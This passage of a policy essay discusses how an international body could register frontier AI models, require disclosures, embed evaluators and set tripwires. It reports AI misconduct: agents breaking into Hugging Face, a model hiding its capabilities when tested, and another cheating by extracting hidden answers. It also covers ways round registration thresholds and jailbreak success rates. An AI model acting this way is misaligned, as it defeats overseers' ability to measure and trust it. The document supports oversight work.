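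New York gets some information about models in other ways. Developers publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and large developers also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are currently due 30 days after the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An official who wanted a list of every frontier model in use at a company would still have to compile it from these reports and summaries.

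The American order went furthest in covering models still in development. President Biden's administration asked companies what training they had under way or planned, who held the parameters, how they protected them, and what happened when testers tried to make the model misbehave. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover the next six months. No model had reached the threshold by then, according to McKernon and colleagues, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Because a reporting duty that rests on an executive order can end in a day, an international body has reason to ask states to put registration into law.

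### What an entry contains and who reads it

McKernon and colleagues want each register entry to cover the developer, the model's size and general design, its training compute and data, hardware, security measures, test results and functions, how the developer monitors it after release, and whether its parameters are public. They describe the register as minimal, but this is a long list. Test results and security measures need explanation and argument, so they fit better in a separate safety report that the entry refers to.

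The sample below is for an invented model. It keeps the basic facts and adds the model's ancestry and internal use, which a register needs to track models across versions and before release.

| Field | Sample entry | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Register number | FM-2027-014 | Public |
| Developer | Example Labs Ltd, registered in State A | Public |
| Emergency contact | Named officer, reachable at any hour | National authority, proposed body |
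| Model and family | Example-3, first version in the Example-3 family | Public after release |
| Status | Internal use since 2 March 2027; release planned for June | National authority, proposed body |
| Parent models | New training run; about a tenth of the data written by Example-2 | National authority |
| Parameters | 2 trillion, of which 200 billion active | National authority |
| Training data | 40 trillion tokens of web text, code, licensed books and artificial text | National authority |
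| Training compute | Pretraining 4.8 × 10^25; reinforcement learning 6.4 × 10^25; total 1.1 × 10^26 | National authority; proposed body sees "above 10^26" |
| Place of training | Two data centres in State A | National authority; proposed body sees the country |
| Parameters published? | No | Public after release |
| High-risk areas | Cyberattack: developer's tests show substantial ability | National authority, proposed body |
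| Safety report | Reference number of the latest report | National authority |
| Next update due | 1 September 2027 | National authority |

The compute row shows why the counting method matters. If only pretraining compute counted, Example-3 would fall below a registration threshold of 10^26.

Deciding who may read each item in the register means weighing the risks of disclosing it. A description of a model's design or data sources would help competitors, and McKernon and colleagues worry that details of training methods could help someone build a similar model without the knowledge to do it safely. They want the register to be as confidential as is practical, and run by government with little outsourcing. But they also want companies that buy access to a model to check that it is registered, which requires at least the model's name and registration status to be public.

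The proposed body needs less information than the national authority does. It could link incidents to models and compare states' registers with only a registration number, a contact, a country, a compute range and the model's status. It would learn little that a rival government could use to copy the model. McKernon and colleagues hope that states will recognise each other's registrations and perhaps one day share a single register. This common core would be an easy way to begin, because states could still ask their own developers for more.

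### Keeping entries up to date

The hard part of updating the register is deciding when a changed model counts as a new one. GPT-3 was a set of eight models when OpenAI published it in 2020, and McKernon and colleagues counted at least fifty under the name four years later. They would let a developer register a family of models, with full details only for the strongest version on each measure: size, compute, amount of data and specific dangerous abilities. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the strongest one so far by 20%. Otherwise, the developer would report only its name. A family's registration would also expire after two or three years (they mention both), because better methods make a model of the same size more capable. Developers would check all their entries twice a year. McKernon and colleagues think quarterly reports would put constant pressure on companies and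 add little, while yearly ones would be out of date.

If officials compare each version with the one before it, a developer can get around the 20% rule by adding 19% every time and never file a full entry. Four such steps would roughly double the model's size. Officials can prevent this by measuring each version against the last one with a full entry. They would still miss a version that gains a lot of ability from a small amount of clever training, so a marked improvement in a dangerous skill should require a new entry whatever the model's size. McKernon and colleagues include such a trigger but acknowledge that reliable tests for it do not yet exist.

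### How registration can fail

The simplest failure is that a company doesn't register. New York can charge $1,000 for each day without a statement, or $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company in the scheme. The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first failure to file a required document, which may well include a missing registration. A state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement would work, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). McKernon and colleagues prefer fines set as a percentage of turnover, backed by the buyers' check, which would make an unregistered developer lose its business customers.

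A developer can also divide a system so that no part of it is large enough to register. It might train several specialised models with 9 × 10^25 operations each, just under the 10^26 threshold, and link them with software that sends each question to the most suitable one. Customers would see one product. Similarly, a company could continue training an old model under a new name and count only the new operations. New York's definition addresses this by including the original training run. To cover split systems, a register would have to add up the compute of all the models that a developer sells or uses as a single system.

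A developer could put all its models into one family to save paperwork. McKernon and colleagues propose that every model in a family should meet the strictest rule that applies to any of them. The developer would then have a reason to keep its small, harmless models apart from its most powerful one.

Derivatives made by other companies are harder to regulate. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of this, so the change that matters most for safety falls far below the threshold. New York's wording could create the opposite problem. It adds the compute used in the original training run to that used in later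 fine-tuning, so on one reading a small firm that adapts a frontier model becomes a frontier developer, though it would not have to register unless its revenue was over $500 million.

Open-weight models are harder to track because anyone can produce a derivative without telling the original developer. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published, so an entry made on the day of publication leaves the authority no time to act. New York lets developers publish their report on a model when they release it, which is reasonable for a closed model but too late for an open-weight one. A register could ask for entries on open-weight models some weeks before release.

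The register could also store a digital fingerprint of the published file, a short code calculated from its contents. This would let investigators recognise an exact copy after an incident. But any change to the parameters alters the code completely, so it wouldn't identify a modified version. One advantage of registering open-weight models instead of restricting them is that they stay available to the countries that, as Gomes argues, depend on them.

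A register that lists models only after release may never include those in internal use. New York's law covers some developers of such models, because a company counts as a frontier developer once it begins training a large enough model. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the state's new testing centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which leaves a gap for unreleased models. An international register would have the same gap if states shared only their public lists.

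Military models are the largest omission in the existing schemes. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. New York's law defines a "person" to cover companies and other non-governmental organisations, so a federal laboratory would not have to register. Since the same model can serve a bank or an army, a state could agree to register every large training run by a company before anyone decides how the model will be used. If the model later went to the defence ministry, the entry would record only the transfer. For models that a defence ministry trains itself, the body would have to rely on the state's word unless it could count the chips.

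## Deciding what must be disclosed, and to whom

An official can learn from a register entry that a model exists and who built it. To judge whether the model is dangerous, the official also needs to know how it performed in tests, which safeguards limit it, how much compute went into it, how well the company protects its parameters and what the company's own staff use it for. A disclosure rule has to specify who receives each of these facts and when.

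As with the register, a national authority needs more detail than the proposed body, whose members include rival states. Publishing the information lets independent scientists check a company's claims, but it also informs competitors and anyone planning an attack.

### Facts, readers and moments

The table lists the recommended recipient for each kind of fact. It assumes a body that, like the Venice one, would not examine companies itself. Other states would see what the body sees.

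| Kind of fact | Recommended reader | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | National authority in full; proposed body sees the level reached on a common scale; public sees a summary | The authority may have to act on the details, while other governments mainly need to know how serious the ability is |
| Test questions and transcripts | National authority and outside evaluators | A developer could train a model to pass known questions, and a transcript of a successful attack can teach the attack |
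| Safeguards | Public sees what they should prevent and how well they did in tests; national authority also sees known weaknesses | Scientists can judge the protection without learning how to get round it |
| Security of the parameters | National authority; proposed body sees whether the company meets an agreed standard | A list of weaknesses would help a thief |
| Scale of training | National authority sees the exact compute; proposed body sees a range | The exact figure helps rivals work out how efficient the developer's methods are |
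| Training methods | National authority and outside evaluators, on the company's premises | Rivals would gain most from these, and officials seldom need their own copy |
| Internal use | National authority; proposed body sees which models above an early-warning threshold are in use; public sees yearly totals | A model can do harm before release, but the details reveal a company's plans |
| Redactions and refusals of access | Public | Readers can then tell how much the published text leaves out |

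When developers should disclose information depends on what it is. A public summary of test results can wait until release, but officials need to know about internal use earlier, for the same reasons that favour early registration. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining how Anthropic uses AI to develop AI. Most of the speed-up in development came from unreleased models that Anthropic had built over the previous six months, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

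Several American proposals therefore call for information before release. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an outline for legislation on 30 November 2026 that would require a risk assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an article hostile to the plan, reported that the company would share sensitive parts with evaluators or regulators but would not necessarily publish them.

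*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, sets different disclosure schedules for the public and the government. Developers would publish their safety frameworks, and would release test results along with each model. Every quarter they would also tell the government, in confidence, how far they had automated their own research, and would report any major change within four business days. The public would see this automation data only in an annual report that combines the companies' figures. With so few companies in the scheme, though, combining the figures may not hide much. If one developer is far ahead, its rivals could probably guess which company had moved the average.

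### What current rules require

The EU imposes the most detailed duties. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter Yoshua Bengio helped to draft, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the Act also binds companies that don't sign. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

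Signatories write two main documents. The safety framework sets out how the company identifies severe risks in general, what level of risk it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches that level. The model report applies this method to one model. According to the law firm BCLP, it describes the risks the developer found, how it analysed them and what it did about them, and the developer must give it to the EU's AI Office before placing the model on the market. The AI Office receives both documents in full. Developers have to publish only summaries, and only where doing so helps others assess or reduce the risks. They can remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken a safeguard. Companies that build products on a model receive technical documentation about it under the Code's commitments, as listed by the Future of Life Institute.

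Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can request information from a developer, including information that the developer left out of its model report. The request must include its purpose, a deadline and a warning of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Answers that contain trade secrets stay confidential.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. They also send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. A developer can redact the public documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. It must also keep the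 full text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the redactions were justified.

California's SB 53 does not require an outside audit. Legislators added an audit requirement in July 2025 and then removed it, and New York's legislators also dropped theirs, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and codes by CSIS, an American think tank. In both states the developer only has to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits every year from 2028. Until then, an official reading an Illinois developer's framework will have to take the company's word for much of it or investigate separately.

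The closest thing to an international disclosure form is a voluntary questionnaire that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has run since February 2025. It accompanies the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries agreed in 2023 under the Hiroshima AI Process. Companies describe how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. There is no confidential section, so a company has good reason to leave out anything sensitive. The questions also concern the company's general practices, so an authority could not use the answers to decide what to do about one model. The proposed body could still borrow the form, which companies from several countries have already filled in.

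CSIS found that all nine texts in its comparison require or recommend a published safety framework, often with redactions. Publishing a framework therefore looks like a possible minimum for an international agreement, though ARI points out that the state laws do not guarantee that a framework is adequate. A company can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

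In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed a way to rely less on companies' written accounts. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine its training process as well as its finished models. They could do this "at the level of nuts and bolts", he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised that his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

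METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, had already seen the value of access when they investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Investigators working only from the first batch of documents would have missed the additional transcripts.

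The investigation also exposed a weakness of voluntary access. METR and Redwood stood by their findings, but said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This worry affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

Publication rights became the main dispute. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. More than 200 researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators have control over their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

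On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Excluding architecture could matter for safety, because a change in it might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

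Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

- Evaluators at the lowest level make narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish.
- At the middle level they see more and can publish without approval. The company can redact specific information, and they can publicly challenge the redactions.
- At the highest level, where METR is, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the middle level.

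SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it was still finalising contracts with assessors, and it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whatever the reason, an evaluator who depends on frank interviews will learn less if employees fear for their jobs. By December the blogger thezvi thought neither company had given evaluators full employee-like access, because both also had intellectual property to protect (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

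Evaluators also need to be independent of the company. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted. Anthropic's own legislative proposals include a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies cannot choose the most lenient one, according to The Decoder. ARI proposes that the government do all the examining at first. If enough qualified private firms emerged later, each developer would choose one firm for each type of risk and the government would assign another.

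In his November outline, Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators compulsory. They could come from the government or from private organisations it licenses, an arrangement he compared to bank supervision. This would fit the Venice scheme quite well, because the proposed body could require each national authority to have a team inside a company instead of putting foreign staff there. It could also ask the team to report whenever the company refused it access.

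States would still differ on who may inspect developers. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that China's regulators can inspect a provider's training data and algorithms, but that Chinese rules give outside evaluators no continuing role during development. An international standard could accept either government inspectors or licensed evaluators, provided their access begins before release.

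### What a useful report gives away

The information that best explains a risk is often the most useful to someone who wants to create it. An authority that wants to know how quickly AI is speeding up AI research has to ask which techniques produced the gain, and a rival could copy those techniques. The most informative part of a report on safeguards is the list of prompts that defeated them, which an attacker could reuse.

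The clearest case so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and its estimate, based on benchmarks, that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (uncertainty range 1.5 to 2.8). But METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

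Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons may be sound, but they support the same redactions, so an outsider cannot tell how much the company removed for safety and how much for profit. A national authority with the full text could judge this, and could order the company to restore a passage it removed only to avoid embarrassment.

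The usual remedy is to prepare several versions of the same report. Suppose Example-3, the invented model from the register, took over 13 of 20 simulated company networks in a test. Evaluators on the developer's premises could read the transcripts of all 20 attempts. The national authority would receive the score, a description of the networks and an account of how testers got past the safeguards. The proposed body would learn that the model had reached, say, level three of five for cyberattack, and whether the safeguards had passed. The public would learn that the model can break into some company networks, that the developer blocks such requests and that the authority has seen the evidence. If the developer makes the shorter versions by cutting the full one and marking each cut, readers can see where something is missing.

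**Summaries.** A summary protects details but lets its author choose what to emphasize. In August 2026, Anthropic stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

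In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed an early-warning threshold. The public summary was defensible, but it would have given readers little reason to suspect this. Someone who has read both the full and public versions should therefore confirm publicly that the summary is fair.

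Officials can read the most sensitive material in a secure, guarded reading room, without phones and without taking copies. This lowers the risk that a hacker will steal an entire archive from a government office. It works for a description of training methods or a security audit, but poorly for thousands of transcripts, which analysts would need to search on isolated computers in the room. Readers can also remember good ideas, so admitting a rival state's officials is riskier than admitting a country's own.

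**Results without methods.** The developer could also report only a model's scores. This would conceal the test questions and any dangerous procedure, but a score alone is hard to interpret. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings of a test. National institutes could reduce this problem by agreeing on a few secret tests and running them in the same way, so that the results the body received would mean the same thing in each country.

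None of these remedies hides everything. From a model's level alone, a rival government can learn that a certain ability is achievable and which company has it, and this may be enough to attract spies. The body could report the highest level reached in each country without naming the model, at least until release, but that would hide little where a country has only one or two leading developers.

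### How disclosure fails

A developer can mislead without writing anything false by reporting only some of its results, as drug companies have done with clinical trials. One sign is a test that is reported for one model and dropped for the next without explanation. Another is a score from a single setting, such as a short time limit, when the model is known to do better with more time. An authority can require a list of all planned tests in advance and then check whether any are missing from the report. Under the EU's Code, developers also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder to show only flattering examples.

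Boilerplate is text so general that it would be true of almost any model. For example, a developer may promise "robust testing" and "appropriate safeguards" in a report without giving a threshold, a score or a reason for choosing the test. Officials can spot boilerplate by looking for paragraphs that stay the same from one model to the next and claims that no result could contradict. ARI would require developers to state their thresholds in terms of model behaviour or test results, explain why their tests are sufficient and specify when they will notify the government.

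More detailed requirements may not help if a company treats the report as a formality. thezvi doubts that anyone could design a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for California's law alongside its own safety policy, and takes this as evidence that a company will prepare one document for the law and use another. A second document isn't necessarily deceptive, since the law may cover different things from the company's policy. But an authority that finds two documents should ask which one staff follow when the documents conflict, and evaluators inside the company can check the answer.

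Late reports are easier to detect. METR's review of the July models appeared on 5 November, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two newer ones. An outside review takes time, so the delay doesn't prove bad faith, but an accurate report can still describe a model the company has stopped using. The warning signs are a report dated after internal use began, or test results for an earlier version than the one now running. If the register records when internal use started and which version is in use, officials can find both by comparing the entry with the report.

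## Setting tripwires and the response to them

An authority can receive an accurate report that a model has become dangerous and still have no agreed way to respond. A tripwire sets the response in advance. The Venice signatories didn't describe one, so whoever designs the body has to work out the details.

### The parts of a tripwire

A complete tripwire has seven parts. The example in the table comes from the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky. The example concerns the risk that a model could guide a beginner through making a chemical or biological weapon.

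| Part | Karnofsky's example |
|---|---|
| Harm feared | Someone without expertise releases a weapon that causes a catastrophe |
| Capability that would enable it | The model can advise such a person as well as a human expert could |
| Test | Beginners attempt a harmless task of similar difficulty with the model's help, and a control group attempts it without |
| Score that counts as crossing | A beginner with perhaps $50,000 and six months would have more than a 10% chance of success |
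| Required response | Release the model only where determined users fail to get this advice from it, and store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it |
| Deadline | Before the developer deploys or even stores a model with the capability |
| Who may lift it | Left open |

Karnofsky treats enforcement as a separate question, so the last row is empty. He mentions company boards and outside auditors but expects that regulation will eventually have to back the commitments. If the developer decides when it has done enough, it can make the tripwire as lenient as it wants.

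A tripwire can be an event instead of a score on a test. For instance, a developer might have to stop a training run whenever a model escapes its test environment, whatever its scores. Nobody needs to predict which ability would make an escape possible, but the response comes only after something has gone wrong.

### From red lines to if-then commitments

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the scientists' Beijing meeting, lists five red lines:

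- copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help
- taking actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially helping anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
- carrying out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines

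Senior Chinese officials who met the scientists in Beijing were enthusiastic about the statement, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The scientists wanted tests to be in place for each red line before there was a meaningful risk of a model crossing it, and they put the burden of proof on developers.

The signatories wrote that no system should be "able to" carry out cyberattacks. Read strictly, this forbids the ability even in a model that refuses every request to use it. On power-seeking, they forbade only actions. A regulator therefore has to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off, and that choice could determine whether the model passes.

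The early-warning thresholds that the scientists added in Venice leave a margin below the red lines, and Karnofsky's if-then commitments include a similar margin. A developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if the protections are not ready. Since tests can miss capabilities, the developer acts when results suggest that the capability is near. Karnofsky thought this could be a compromise between people who expect dangerous models soon and people who don't, because the second group would expect to pay for little more than testing.

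Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed criteria for choosing the capabilities. There should be a plausible account of how the capability leads to harm, and it might emerge fairly soon. The necessary protections should be difficult enough to need planning, since a company can simply adopt cheap ones straight away. Without them there should be a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. His six candidates are:

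- helping a non-expert make a basic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state develop advanced ones
- raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of software flaws
- making professional persuasion far more cost-effective
- automating AI research, or greatly accelerating it

Finally, the description should be precise enough to guide a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For biological weapons, this might be a laboratory trial in which the model guides amateurs through a safe but equally difficult task. Such trials are slow and expensive, so developers can use cheaper tests that a model must pass to have any hope of passing the limit eval. Developers can be reassured if a model fails one of these, though a pass is little evidence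 of the dangerous capability. Even a model that passes the limit eval might lack that capability, but since no harder test is available, Karnofsky would have developers act as if the model had it.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, published in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly's high-level week, brought the idea back to governments. It called for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", in operation and robustly enforced by the end of 2026, but didn't specify what the lines should be. More than 300 prominent people have now signed it, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes, according to the campaign's page, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*. The deadline is only weeks away, and states have no body that could enforce red lines.

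One way to choose tripwires is to start from what companies already accept. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda, suggests merging the large laboratories' thresholds so that campaigners can say all the laboratories "already support this minimum red line". Governments might agree to such a line quickly, but it could not be stricter than the most permissive company's policy, and companies revise their policies.

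### How company tripwires have worked

At the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model. The best test of such a promise so far came in August 2026, when OpenAI suspected that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest level in its policy.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security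 controls. An internal group of senior staff recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

The response had little detail because OpenAI expected to add more later. It wrote in 2025 that it would probably update the framework before any model became Critical. A critique from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response. OpenAI was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and by then it already suspected that Astra was Critical.

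The main events took less than a month:

- **7 August:** OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.
- **18 August:** It disclosed a two-week pause in some training and said its largest planned run was still on hold.
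- **28 August:** It restarted the large run.
- **1 September:** It announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.
- **3 September:** It began to release the model.

Because of the tripwire, OpenAI accepted delays, monitored every use of Astra with tools, and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. But it continued some training and testing of Astra that met the new controls. Whether this complied with the promise to halt depends on when OpenAI had "specified" adequate safeguards, which OpenAI itself judged.

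Much of the slowdown also had a cause other than the tripwire. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the two-week training pause came after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. By the time OpenAI began to suspect that Astra was Critical, that incident had already led it to harden its research systems. Without the incident, the tripwire might have produced a milder response.

The finding rested on expert judgement. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a well-defended browser and operating system, and it broke into both. This is strong evidence of skill, but nobody had fixed in advance how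 many systems count as "many". A company keen to release its model could have rated the same results High.

During the same weeks, OpenAI wrote a much more precise tripwire for its own monitoring, with a clear trigger, a deadline and named responsibilities for staff. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an automatic monitor that alerts staff when a model has probably breached a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

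Anthropic's policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true, because a model might greatly help a skilled team without enabling it to make something new. But under the Beijing wording, no system may "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design such weapons, and a regulator who used it could well have decided that Mythos 5 had crossed the line.

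Companies can also withdraw a promised response. Anthropic's 2024 policy committed the company to pausing development when its safeguards fell short. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception, which lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must say so publicly, stay more protective than the other developer and judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. Karnofsky expected such escape clauses in voluntary promises, because a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful one.

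### What an international tripwire would have changed

If the proposed body had existed in August 2026, with the United States as a member and an agreed tripwire for cyber capability, it would have made little difference to notification, since OpenAI told the public within a day. The duty to notify would matter more for a company that preferred to keep quiet.

The decision to release Astra would have been made quite differently under the Venice scheme. OpenAI announced the Critical finding and its approval of its own safeguards on the same day, and began the release two days later. Under the scheme, independent auditors would have checked the safety case first, and the state could have required independent experts to approve it. They might have agreed with OpenAI, but they would have had to consider imperfect test results. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests with prompts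 designed to defeat its safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915^10) of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has other defences, including monitors that detect suspicious accounts, so the real figure should be lower, but an outside expert would want to know by how much.

An agreed tripwire would also have bound OpenAI's competitors, weakening the case for escape clauses. That benefit depends on which states join. If a tripwire covered only American companies, they would still worry about Chinese competitors, and the United States has opposed a global regulator.

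An international tripwire would not have prevented Astra from existing. OpenAI discovered the capability by testing a model it had already trained, and an international test at the same stage would not have found it any sooner. Earlier warning would require tests during training, or a lower threshold that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's less capable predecessor, might have crossed.

### How many attempts a test needs

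A tripwire with a numerical score removes some of this discretion, but the score has to be based on enough attempts. In one evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, a model completed a simulated cyberattack in 3 of 10 attempts. That gives an estimated success rate of 30%, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65% (the 95% confidence interval). If the tripwire were set at 20%, evaluators could not tell from this result whether the model had crossed it.

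Showing that a model lacks an ability takes even more attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% fails each attempt with probability 0.95, so it fails *n* times in a row with probability 0.95^n. To rule out a rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, testers need enough straight failures to bring this below 0.05:

0.95^58 ≈ 0.051, and 0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

Testers need 59 straight failures to rule out a success rate of 5% with 95% confidence, and 299 to rule out a rate of 1%. Ten straight failures, which may look reassuring, rule out only rates above about 26%.

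The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Sixty attempts on one simulated network mostly show how the model does on that network, so testers should spread the attempts over many networks. More attempts don't help if a model can recognise a test and hide what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to.

A test can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. The table gives the chance of each error, assuming governments consider a success rate of 5% tolerable and one of 20% dangerous.

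| Rule for crossing the line | False alarm (true rate 5%) | Missed crossing (true rate 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 success in 20 attempts | 64% | 1% |
| At least 3 in 20 | 8% | 21% |
| At least 5 in 20 | 0.3% | 63% |
| At least 4 in 60 | 35% | 0.1% |
| At least 7 in 60 | 3% | 3% |

With 20 attempts, any rule that avoids most false alarms also misses many dangerous models. Tripling the attempts makes both errors rare.

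Repeated tests bring back the problem if the developer can choose the best result. Under the rule of 3 in 20, a dangerous model passes 21% of the time. If its developer can run the test five times and submit the best result, the chance of at least one pass rises to 68%. The rules should therefore fix the number of attempts beforehand, just as drug trials set their rules for stopping early in advance.

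### When the scoring rule decides

Even with enough attempts, testers may disagree about what counts as success. METR (2026) ran into this with GPT-5.6 Sol when it tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard tools. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

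- With cheating counted as failure, which is METR's standard method, the time horizon was about 11 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- With the cheating attempts thrown out, it was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400.
- With cheating counted as success, it was over 270 hours.

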